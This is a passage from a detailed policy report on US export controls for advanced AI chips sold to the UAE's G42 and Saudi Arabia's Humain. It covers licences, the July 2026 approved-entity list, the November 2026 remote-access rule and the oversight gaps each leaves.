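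Dispersal would have mixed effects on the other two risks. It should make little difference to the checks on who rents the chips, because an operator can monitor customers at ten sites over a network almost as easily as at one. Model weights would be more exposed, since every site that ran OpenAI's models would need its own copies. But a smaller site might suit a single American tenant, which could take over the whole building and hire its own guards. That would remove the awkward division between an Emirati landlord and an American operator, though none of the reported plans includes such an arrangement.

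### The first 200 megawatts

G42's partners originally promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, narrowed the date to the third quarter, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were working on the site at the time. By June 2026, after the Iranian attacks, the expected opening had moved to "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

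In December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computing equipment before regular use. The project had therefore missed Al Mubarak's date by more than two months, and the war is a plausible reason. Epoch AI's November profile still listed no working AI chips there.

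Khazna was also preparing to start the next phase at the campus. This is compatible with Reuters' account if that phase is part of the first gigawatt, which the sources expected to stay where it was. Khazna already builds elsewhere in the country, and *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that it was about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

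## Humain, G42 and the licences issued directly to Gulf companies

Under the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus, American companies would get about four-fifths of the chips. No such split is publicly known for Saudi Arabia. The US and Saudi governments presented the kingdom's AI deals on the same presidential trip in May 2025. These were separate investments, an approach that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis described as a "different playbook". The Saudi developer DataVolt would invest $20 billion in US data centres, and Oracle would spend $14 billion in the kingdom over ten years. A new Saudi company, Humain, would buy American chips for itself.

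Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain that month and owns it. The fund has about $900 billion and has paid for most of Humain's growth, according to *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). Microsoft holds a stake in G42 and a seat on its board, but no American company is publicly known to have either at Humain.

### Who would own and run Humain's chips

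Humain signed up several large American technology companies within its first six months. Their announcements are much more precise about size than about who would control the hardware.

| Partner | Announced size | Owner of the chips | Operator | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips over three years, some in the US | Humain | Humain, unless a partner runs the site | Plan, with some chips delivered |
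| AMD and Cisco | 500 megawatts over five years, then a joint venture of up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 | Humain or the joint venture | Not stated | First systems running |
| Amazon | Up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh | Not stated | Amazon | Plan |
| xAI | More than 500 megawatts | Not stated | Not stated | Plan |
| Qualcomm | 200 megawatts from 2026 | Probably Humain | Probably Humain | Target, with a first customer |

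The Nvidia agreement is the largest. Nvidia (2025) said in May that Humain planned to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. In November the companies raised the plan to as many as 600,000 chips over three years and added sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. SemiAnalysis called the first 18,000 chips an order, but Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in August that the company had Saudi approval to buy them and still needed "the approval of the US government", as quoted in Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025).

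Amazon's role would be the closest to Microsoft's in the UAE. Amazon (2025) announced joint plans with Humain to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh, some from Nvidia and some of Amazon's own design. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reports that Amazon's cloud division would deploy and manage the chips. Amazon could then see which accounts used the chips and close those accounts if necessary. But Humain would also resell Amazon's services, so a Chinese front company might deal only with Humain. G42's right to resell Microsoft's services creates the same weakness.

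xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would use its site to train and run its Grok models. If xAI operates the machines, Humain is mainly a landlord, and the biggest risk is that someone steals Grok's model weights. If Humain operates them, a Saudi state company would control the accounts and logs at xAI's first large site abroad.

The AMD deal was worth $10 billion, according to Fortune (2025). AMD and Cisco later agreed to form a joint venture with Humain, which could give the two American companies a say in how it runs its data centres. But both mainly sell equipment, which is a different business from checking cloud customers. Qualcomm started with a non-binding memorandum in May 2025. By October, Humain was "targeting" 200 megawatts of Qualcomm chips, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm. Humain intends to use these chips to run finished models.

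None of the companies has published a contract, so some of these deals may be more binding than they appear from the announcements. The deal sizes may also overlap, because Humain's 600,000 Nvidia chips could already include those that Amazon and xAI would use.

### 600,000 chips announced, 35,000 licensed

Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips on 19 November 2025. Hours later, the Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 GB300s each to Humain and G42, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). Humain's licence covered about 6 per cent of the chips it planned to buy.

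That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because chips for Humain's American sites would not need an export licence. The licensed quantity was also nearly twice the initial 18,000 chips. But the Amazon site alone would need more than four times as many chips as the licence allowed.

Even with a licence for every chip, Humain would have lacked the buildings and electricity in Saudi Arabia to run most of them for several years. Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300s would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, so 600,000 would need about 1.7 gigawatts. Saudi Arabia's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to official figures that Hancock cites. Humain hopes to have 1.9 gigawatts of its own by 2030.

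In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a much smaller addition of 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that installation would begin in late 2026 with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation, which includes the GB300, and continue in 2027 with the newer Vera Rubin chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer would take 50 of the 84 megawatts. Humain would probably run the chips for this American tenant, whereas Microsoft runs the chips in its own UAE data centres and may rent them to Gulf customers.

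### What the Commerce Department approved

The U.S. Department of Commerce's four-paragraph announcement, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, allows each company to buy "the equivalent of" 35,000 GB300s, which suggests that other chips could count towards the limit according to their computing power. If so, Humain's AMD chips might come out of the same allowance, and each Vera Rubin chip would use up more of it than a GB300. The department has not explained how it calculates equivalence.

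The allowances are large compared with earlier licences. At Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit numbers, one GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s, so each company could have about 88,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft's licences through September 2025 allowed it about 25,800 in the UAE. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have limited buyers in each country to a combined total of about 50,000 under ordinary licences over three years. At full rated speed, 88,000 H100-equivalents could do enough computation in about two weeks to reach that rule's threshold for restricted training runs.

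On security, the department said only that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. "Engaging" may mean that the details were still under discussion when the department announced the approvals, or that BIS was explaining finished terms to the buyers.

The statement refers to approvals for G42 and Humain, but the licensee is normally the exporter, so Nvidia or a server manufacturer probably applied for the licences. That company would then bear much of the legal exposure inside the United States, although G42 and Humain can also break export law by violating the licence conditions.

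BIS has been more open about sales to China. Its January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200 restricts remote access through conditions on the exported hardware, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Buyers face limits on renting the chips to companies whose ultimate parent is in China, Iran, Russia or several other countries. BIS probably put the same restriction in the Gulf licences, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

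### A change in who held the chips

G42's approval for 35,000 chips was well within the 100,000 a year that the May 2025 draft reportedly gave it, but it departed from the practice of licensing only American operators. The permits that BIS issued in October had excluded G42 and sent every chip to data centres that American companies would run, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. About six weeks later, the approval allowed G42 to buy chips itself.

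Whether G42 controls its 35,000 chips depends on where they go. G42 said the approval would speed up Stargate UAE, where Oracle and OpenAI are due to operate the chips. An American company will still control the accounts if G42's chips go there, but not if they go to G42's own cloud business.

Humain's case is a clearer departure because its licence was not tied to any publicly known limit on the Saudi share of the chips, and no American company has said it would operate the chips Humain bought for its own cloud.

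### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

To address the lack of an American operator, G42 says it will keep its licensed chips inside its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). G42 lists controls on access to buildings and networks, staff screening and continuous monitoring. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* also lists activity logs and the segregation of systems or data.

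G42 says the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of hundreds of security measures from the US government's standards agency. Organisations choose which measures to apply according to the risk, so a company can follow the catalogue's principles and still have weak security in places. The Diffusion Rule was stricter because it set a fixed baseline and required an outside assessment every year. G42 may meet that standard, but it has not published an assessment.

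It is also unclear who approved the RTE. G42's press release, carried by AAP, says it was "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. That could mean BIS inspected and approved it, or that someone else judged it against BIS's guidelines. The Commerce Department's statement does not mention the RTE.

The clearest official American endorsement of the RTE comes from a working group of the two governments. Its text, reproduced by UAE Preferred, says both sides regard the RTE as a "gold-standard" system and describes it as already operational. It also mentions G42's efforts to improve the system in line with "jointly agreed security and governance requirements", so the governments have evidently agreed on some requirements. The text does not say what they are or whether anyone has tested G42 against them.

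In February 2026 G42 announced an addition to the RTE under Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 would voluntarily use "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications". *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes him as saying that this could give American policymakers "total transparency" about access to G42's clusters.

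The shared monitoring system is called the "common operating picture", and accounts differ on whether it exists yet. G42 said in a November 2025 press release that the chip licences built on a common operating picture that the two countries had developed. Three months later, Helberg said G42 had agreed to build one. The working group wrote that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it, while the UAE Embassy says it "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility" over the chips. Perhaps G42 had agreed on a basic design by November and built the system later. Until someone describes a working version, it is safer to speak, as Helberg did, of what the system "could" do.

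Even a finished system would not show whether a customer had told the truth about its owners. Cryptographic tracking generally means that a machine signs each record in a way that exposes later changes. Suppose the hypothetical Singapore company rents 3,000 chips from G42 and lies about its parent in Shenzhen. The system could prove to BIS that G42 had not altered the customer's name, the dates or the number of chips, but the false ownership information would remain in the record. An investigator would still have to find out who owned the customer, and G42 would earn rent until somebody discovered the lie.

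American officials would still be better off than under a system of occasional reports. They would know who a customer was while it was still using the chips, and they could investigate without asking G42 first. This would be an advantage over Microsoft's arrangement, in which BIS is not publicly known to receive any customer records automatically. The advantage depends on whether officials can search the records themselves or see only a summary that G42 prepares.

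That access might be delicate partly because of how G42's security work began. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* traces the work to the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law that lets American investigators demand customer data from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft even when they store it abroad. The UAE saw the law as a threat to its control over its own data, and G42 began building secure systems partly in response. It later offered those systems to the US government as a means of oversight. The two aims are compatible if officials can see who uses the chips but not the customers' data.

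Humain has no publicly known equivalent of the RTE. Amin has said that Humain gave US officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy from Huawei, but he has not named a compliance system. The Commerce Department used the same words about both companies, so Humain presumably has to report something. Its customer checks matter at least as much as G42's because its AMD chips already serve customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

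### Which chips have arrived

Humain received its first chips within six weeks of the approval. Amin announced the delivery on LinkedIn on 29 December 2025. His post included a photograph but not the number of chips, and he said he wanted them running before the new year. Just Security reports that some Saudi government services have since used the hardware.

G42 waited longer for its chips. On 8 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and that others would follow. Microsoft had already brought thousands of Nvidia chips into the country under its earlier licences, although The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) describes the new batch as the first such shipment to arrive there. Just Security identifies G42 as the recipient and says only this first batch had reached it before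 the export rules changed in July. Nobody gave the number of chips in this delivery either. By November, Epoch AI still listed no working chips at Stargate UAE, so G42 had either installed the batch elsewhere or not yet switched it on.

Neither government has explained why the Saudi delivery came months before G42's. Just Security attributes slow exports to the region as a whole to concerns within the US bureaucracy. The war with Iran also began before G42's chips arrived, and Humain may have had a suitable building ready.

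By September 2026 Humain had a cloud service running on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips for government and business customers, as TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports. The software company Adobe was moving some work onto Humain's Qualcomm chips. It remains unclear how much of its licensed allowance Humain has used.

### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

In July 2026 the US government exempted approved companies in the UAE, including G42, from licensing, but it did not exempt companies in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia was on the 2023 list of destinations for which advanced chip exports needed a licence (reproduced in Squire Patton Boggs, 2023), and BIS kept that requirement when it issued its remote-access rule in November 2026.

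The November rule added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries because of smuggling risks, but it exempts chips going to companies with US headquarters if the exporter reports them. Morrison Foerster describes that exemption only in connection with the five newly restricted countries, so Amazon can apparently send chips to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence but needs one for Riyadh.

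The rule also affects Humain's dealings with Chinese customers. Its threshold for supplying Chinese companies and their subsidiaries, about 760 H100s, is less than 1 per cent of Humain's November 2025 allowance. BIS requires a data centre that already had such customers to get a licence by mid-February 2027 if it wants to keep serving them. Otherwise it could face restrictions on future exports. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, which suggest products or videos, so a Chinese retailer or social media company could rent Saudi computing power for that purpose without this licence. Humain would have to make sure the customer did not use the chips for something else, which is difficult because operators normally cannot see their customers' code.

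Political pressure may make the next licence harder to get. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026 amid a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. Hancock reports that members of Congress used the turmoil to press for tighter chip controls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour its existing Gulf contracts but focus more on compliance and on how buyers use the chips.

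Humain may be trying to become more acceptable in the meantime. It is seeking outside investors and hopes to list in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the consultancy McLarty Associates who also works at the Middle East Institute, told Hancock that outside money would help Humain prepare for a "G42-style arrangement" with the US government. Humain also needs the money because the Public Investment Fund wants its businesses to rely less on the state. A New York listing would require Humain to publish audited accounts and would give US authorities more power over it, although companies' reports to investors rarely cover who rents which chips.

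### The case for and against direct licences

A direct licence puts duties on the company that uses the chips. G42 and Humain know their own staff, buildings and customers, and no American partner has to decide whether to report either company. BIS has none of the financial interests that make Microsoft an awkward auditor of G42, and it can set its own reporting requirements.

The size of the first licences also made sense as a test. In the Middle East Institute memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) calls the 35,000 chips "modest" next to what a gigawatt of computing needs. Soliman saw the approvals as a precedent for much larger exports and a model that other countries could follow. A company that wants hundreds of thousands more chips has good reason to behave well with its first 35,000. The test only works if BIS checks how the company has behaved before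 approving the next batch and is willing to refuse. In G42's case, the US government dropped the licence requirement about two months after the ambassador announced the first delivery, which left little time to learn from the test.

The main argument against direct licences is that they remove an independent check. Under Microsoft's licence, Microsoft, which the UAE government doesn't control, decides who may enter the data centre and which accounts to close. When G42 or Humain owns and operates the chips, the same company chooses the customers, keeps the logs and writes the reports. Each company is also close to the government that would have to investigate it. If the Saudi government, Humain's shareholder, wanted it to host a Chinese partner secretly, the company's managers would have to refuse in order to prevent it.

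BIS is also less able to stop misuse, because its main threat against Humain is to cut off future chips, repairs and support. That threat would be less credible once Humain had filled its data centres.

These drawbacks seem more serious for remote access than for smuggling, because inspectors can count chips no matter who owns them. A direct licence could offset much of the drawbacks by requiring an independent auditor, automatic reports on large customers and a way for American officials to check the logs. The Gulf licences may include all of these.

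Soliman called on the Commerce Department to publish the requirements, which he described as a "vague mandate". His reasons were mostly commercial. Chipmakers and data-centre companies would then know what they had to build, and other governments would know how to qualify. He also wanted a fixed timetable from approval to delivery, because AI chips lose much of their value once a newer generation appears.

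Publication would also help oversight, because Congress and researchers could compare the Saudi terms with the Emirati ones. If the department worries that the details would help attackers, it could publish the standards and keep each site's layout secret, as BIS did in the Diffusion Rule.

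## The July 2026 rule that replaced most UAE licences with a list of approved companies

On 10 July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licences for AI chips going to G42 and to eight American technology companies in the UAE, about two months after the UAE's ambassador announced G42's first licensed chips. BIS named them all on a new approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export rules. Companies on the list can receive advanced chips without accepting licence conditions.

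The rule took effect immediately. Export controls are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public, and BIS classed this rule as "not significant" for regulatory review. It estimated in the Federal Register that exporters would file about 50 fewer licence applications a year, saving them 25 hours and $950. Those figures count only the time spent on forms, and a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

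### Who no longer needs a licence

Before July the UAE was in Country Groups D:3, which is based on concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which is based on concerns about missiles. BIS removed it from both and added it to A:5, the most favoured group, which also contains long-standing NATO allies. Approved buyers in the UAE can now use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). The exception covers some military equipment, satellites and nuclear power technology, as well as thermal cameras for guarding data centres.

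BIS was enforcing its AI chip licence requirement only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5, and for companies with a parent in D:5 or Macau. On its own, moving the UAE to A:5 would have exempted almost every buyer in the country. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE, but lifted it where "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are approved. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the chips.

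| Approved buyer | AI chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | No date set |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No date set |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |

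The list includes the UAE's armed forces, even though the Emirati air force trained with China's in 2024 and American officials had worried about military ties between the two countries. The approval of government agencies doesn't cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, so the telecoms group e&, which works with both Huawei and Amazon, still needs a licence to receive chips.

Khazna, the G42 unit developing the Abu Dhabi campus, is not on the list either. BIS extended the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries but did not do the same for G42. It named G42 Cloud Technology and Core42 individually, which suggests Khazna would need its own approval to receive chips. This is probably manageable if G42 or Oracle takes delivery and Khazna only provides the building.

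BIS set no limit on quantity in the new rule. The draft agreement of May 2025 would reportedly have given G42 a fifth of the UAE's chips, and G42's November 2025 licence allowed it the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Until April 2027, G42 can legally buy as many chips as it can pay for and Nvidia will supply, even if it ends up with more than all the American companies in the country. In practice it is limited by space, and by earlier estimates the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold 70,000 to 100,000 GB300s.

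Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which usually review licence applications, have no stated role. For companies that want to use STA, BIS promises to consider US security interests and the applicant's compliance record, but it gives no criteria for companies that want only chips.

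This process is much lighter than the one BIS designed for data centres in 2024, which required an operator to describe its guards, cybersecurity and customers, and then report twice a year. BIS also left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, approving the companies as a whole rather than particular sites that its officials had inspected.

### Why the government eased the rules

BIS's reasons for the rule mostly concern the US alliance with the UAE. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. It also pointed out that the UAE was the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and had invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. Freifeld noted that the UAE was becoming more important to American strategy on Iran.

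BIS pointed to two protections for technology, the UAE's own trade controls and the American export control officer who works with Emirati authorities. Both are useful against smuggling, but BIS would not learn from either who rents computing power in Abu Dhabi or whether a technician has copied a model.

Just Security suggested that officials wanted to revive stalled investments and reward a vocal supporter in the war. It objected that the United States had given up control over computing power, potentially one of its most valuable assets, without getting much in return. The government could count the UAE's earlier help against Iran as part of that return. That help is a reason to reward an ally, but it does not explain why the reward had to include chips without published security conditions.

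The exemption may also be hard to confine to one country. Just Security expected Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to seek the same terms. The United States would then have to either check many more buyers or explain why its other partners deserve less favourable terms.

Just Security also warned that the rule would encourage companies to build within range of Iranian missiles. Two of its contributors had modelled the economics of data centres, assuming that the war would delay construction by six months, raise construction costs (excluding computing equipment) by 10 per cent, and add insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. If they are right, the war may slow the arrival of chips more than licensing did, at least for American companies that can build at home.

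Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that has done business with the Trump family's crypto company, is not on the approved list, so its chip shipments still need licences. BIS had promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving the firm.

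### G42 as an American company

BIS attached one condition to the approval of G42 and Core42. If they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must reapply to stay on the list. BIS did not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security, which did not name any buyers.

Ownership is only one of the tests that BIS could apply. The table sets out four possible readings of the condition.

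| What BIS might require | What G42 would have to do | What the US government would gain |
|---|---|---|
| US incorporation | Register a new parent company in an American state | A company that US courts can easily reach, though its assets might stay in Abu Dhabi |
| US headquarters | Move its senior managers and main office | Executives and records within reach of American investigators |
| Majority US ownership | Sell or issue enough shares to Americans | Owners with more to lose in the United States |
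| US control | Let American shareholders choose the board and management | Influence over which customers, suppliers and partners G42 accepts |

A company could meet one test and fail the others. If American pension funds bought 60 per cent of G42 in shares with few voting rights, the company would be mostly American-owned, but Sheikh Tahnoon could still chair it and choose its managers. An American board could also run G42 while Emiratis held most of the shares. Control matters most for oversight because the people who run the company decide whether to rent chips to a suspicious customer and whether to tell BIS.

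Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42. For Americans to reach a majority, the Emirati shareholders would have to sell them shares or let G42 issue them many new ones. Either way, the Emirati shareholders would give up much of a company that the UAE regards as central to its AI plans. A sale to Microsoft would also worsen the conflict of interest Microsoft already has as an auditor of G42.

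If G42 became a US company, it would also be subject itself to demands for customer data under the US Cloud Act, the law that its secure systems were partly meant to guard against.

G42 can still apply for renewal if it stays Emirati, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. But under a note to the list, the approval of both companies "shall automatically expire" on 6 April unless BIS gives notice, so G42 would apparently need BIS to act even if it had moved its headquarters to Texas. BIS did not say that the companies would have to give up chips they had already received if their approval ended, so the deadline affects only future deliveries.

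### Three shipments

Suppose that a server maker plans to send 10,000 GB300s to each of three buyers in the UAE in March 2027.

Microsoft needs no licence if it will receive and use the chips itself. It can use them at any of its UAE sites and need not tell BIS who its cloud customers are. The entry and training bans reported in its 2024 licence don't apply to the new chips and have probably lapsed for its older ones. Microsoft may keep similar safeguards as company policy. Its 2024 contract with G42 still exists, although the US government has no publicly known power to enforce it.

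G42 needs no licence either if the chips arrive before its approval expires. If they are delayed until May, the exporter might have to apply for one. If the chips go to Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle can use them because both are on the list. If G42 later wants to transfer 2,000 of them to another of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies, it needs a licence even though the chips stay in the country. The exemption does not require G42 to maintain its Regulated Technology Environment, the compliance system it built for its licensed chips, but the company still has good reason to do so while BIS considers what to do in April.

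The third buyer, an unlisted Emirati cloud firm, needs a licence, and BIS can attach conditions to that licence. The firm could instead apply to join the list, which would probably be faster and would free it from those conditions. It could also avoid both applications by renting computing power from Microsoft or G42. The licence requirement therefore controls whether the firm can possess chips much more than whether it can use them.

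In the third case, BIS based the UAE's licence requirement for the most powerful chips in July on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which it was not enforcing for most other countries and repealed in November. BIS described its new restrictions as additional to "the current license requirements", so it evidently meant to keep the UAE's. But it did not mention the UAE in its summary, so an exporter should check the amended text before sending chips to an unlisted firm.

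### Is a customer who rents chips an end user?

The approved-entity list restricts G42 more if cloud customers count as end users. For example, a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen might rent 3,000 of G42's chips. If the company counts as an end user, G42's exemption does not cover those chips, because not every end user is approved. If it doesn't count, G42 can serve it under the exemption.

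The export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the exported item. A cloud customer uses a chip but never receives it, so it does not seem to meet this definition. BIS also concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A foreign data centre could therefore rent chips to a company that could not lawfully buy them, unless a licence condition or another control prevented it.

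The list would also make little sense if renters counted, because it covers only organisations operating in the UAE. Microsoft would then need a licence before its new chips could serve a hospital in Dubai or a bank in Cairo, which would make its exemption almost worthless for a cloud business.

BIS evidently can treat a renter as a kind of end user. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires licence applicants to list "remote end users" who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are. But BIS did this by adding the word "remote" and asking for the names in a licence application, which approved buyers in the UAE no longer have to file.

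An ordinary cloud customer is therefore almost certainly not an end user under the July rule. A company that leases a whole server hall and sends in its own engineers is a harder case because it comes much closer to receiving the chips. An unlisted company planning such a lease should ask BIS first.

### Which limits survived July

Just Security argued that G42 could now buy chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments. It also argued that the rule had removed limits on Chinese remote access, because BIS had imposed those limits through licences that no longer applied.

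The argument about security conditions is largely right, because the July rule doesn't require companies that receive AI chips to bar certain visitors, meet a cybersecurity standard or report on their customers. G42 may have promised some of these things separately, and the two governments have referred to security requirements they agreed for its compliance system. But nobody has published an agreement that would let BIS penalise G42 for breaking such promises, as it could for breaking a licence condition.

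BIS kept several general controls, and the imagined Singapore tenant is a useful test of each.

The licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent still applies in the UAE. A server maker could not ship 3,000 H100s to the Singapore company's office in Dubai without a licence. But BIS described this as a requirement for exporting goods to such companies, and under its older opinions, renting the company chips that stay with G42 would not count as an export.

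This requirement also has a drafting weakness. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains that BIS introduced it in 2023 as an end-user control in Part 744 of the rules, and that the Diffusion Rule moved it to Part 742. Approval on the UAE list lifts chip requirements in Part 742 but not those in Part 744. A future approved company with a Chinese parent might therefore argue that it was exempt from this requirement. No company now on the list has such a parent, so BIS can avoid the problem by being careful about whom it adds.

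The end-use and end-user controls in Part 744 also remain in force, including for companies on the approved list. They cover weapons programmes, some military and intelligence users, and companies on the Entity List. These controls could apply if G42 knew that its tenant was training a model for China's military intelligence services. They would not generally have stopped the tenant from training an ordinary commercial model before November. When the UAE left D:4, some of the special restrictions on goods for missile and drone programmes there ended.

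Exporters must still keep records for five years. These records would show that G42 received 10,000 chips and when. They would not normally show who rented the chips afterwards, because the exporter has no reason to know. An investigator would have to get that information from G42.

From 10 July until 19 November, Just Security's argument about remote access was correct for ordinary commercial tenants. G42 could have rented the 3,000 chips to the Singapore company without a licence, and no known rule required it to tell BIS. Before July, BIS could forbid such a rental through a licence condition.

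### The November rule on remote access

BIS's interim final rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this as highly unusual for a BIS rule.

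BIS requires a licence to export the chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. If a data centre takes on such customers after delivery, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the hardware, and the owner or operator needs a licence. BIS did not declare that renting computing power was itself an export. Wiley concluded that BIS had narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

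The new control on renting computing power to Chinese-owned companies appears to cover the approved companies in the UAE. BIS placed it in Part 744, and had stated in July that approval on the UAE list does not override Part 744. The control also applies to data centres "wherever located", and its summary exempts commercial recommendation systems but not the UAE. Unless the detailed text provides otherwise, both Microsoft and G42 need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

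The threshold is quite low for a modern data centre. At 16-bit speeds, it equals about 300 GB300s, or a little more than four of the 72-chip cabinets planned for Stargate UAE.

The table compares the new control with what it replaced. The terms of the earlier licences come from BIS announcements or unnamed sources.

| Subject | Earlier licences | July list | Since 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models for Chinese customers | Banned at Microsoft's site | No general ban | Licence needed above the threshold |
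| Running finished models for them | Unknown | No general ban | Licence needed above the threshold |
| Keeping barred people out of the building | Required of Microsoft | No requirement | No known requirement |
| Reports to BIS | Required of G42, details unpublished | None for chips | None known for the UAE |
| Number of chips | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent for G42 | No limit | No limit |

The new rule is stronger than Microsoft's reported licence in that it covers customers who run finished models as well as those who train new ones. It also sets a published standard, unlike the private licences. But it allows a Chinese company to rent a few hundred advanced chips without a licence, whereas Microsoft's training ban had no reported minimum size. BIS can also approve larger rentals case by case.

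The Singapore company could try to stay below the threshold by renting 750 H100s from each of four unconnected operators. Each site would then be just under 12 million units, provided it had no other Chinese-owned customers. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads as a single system. The four sites might count as linked if they were training one model, but probably not if they were working on separate smaller models. No single operator would see the whole arrangement, and approved companies in the UAE have no known duty to send BIS the records that would reveal it.

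G42 could not safely avoid asking questions about its customers, because the export rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and BIS expects data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A customer with a convincing false history might still get through. BIS would then have to show that G42 had missed or ignored warning signs, and G42 would hold most of the records BIS needed.

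The July 2026 rule does not restore the physical and cybersecurity conditions either. BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on exporting model weights. OpenAI and the other American developers therefore have to protect their models in the UAE mainly through their own security and contracts.

BIS has weaker reporting requirements for the UAE than for some countries it considers risky. American companies can receive chips without a licence in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil only if BIS gets monthly reports, but the UAE exemption has no such condition. If G42 moves its headquarters to the United States, it might qualify for the exemption in those five countries too. It would then face stricter reporting requirements for chips in Singapore than for the much larger number it plans to install in Abu Dhabi.

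BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may still change it. Lawyers may also dispute how it applies to the past. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier data centres with Chinese remote customers "significant but contestable".

The US government has some new leverage over the UAE. BIS warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, so the UAE could lose the A:5 status it gained in July. This threat puts pressure on the Emirati government as well as on G42, but it would be hard to carry out against a military partner whose help Washington wants against Iran.

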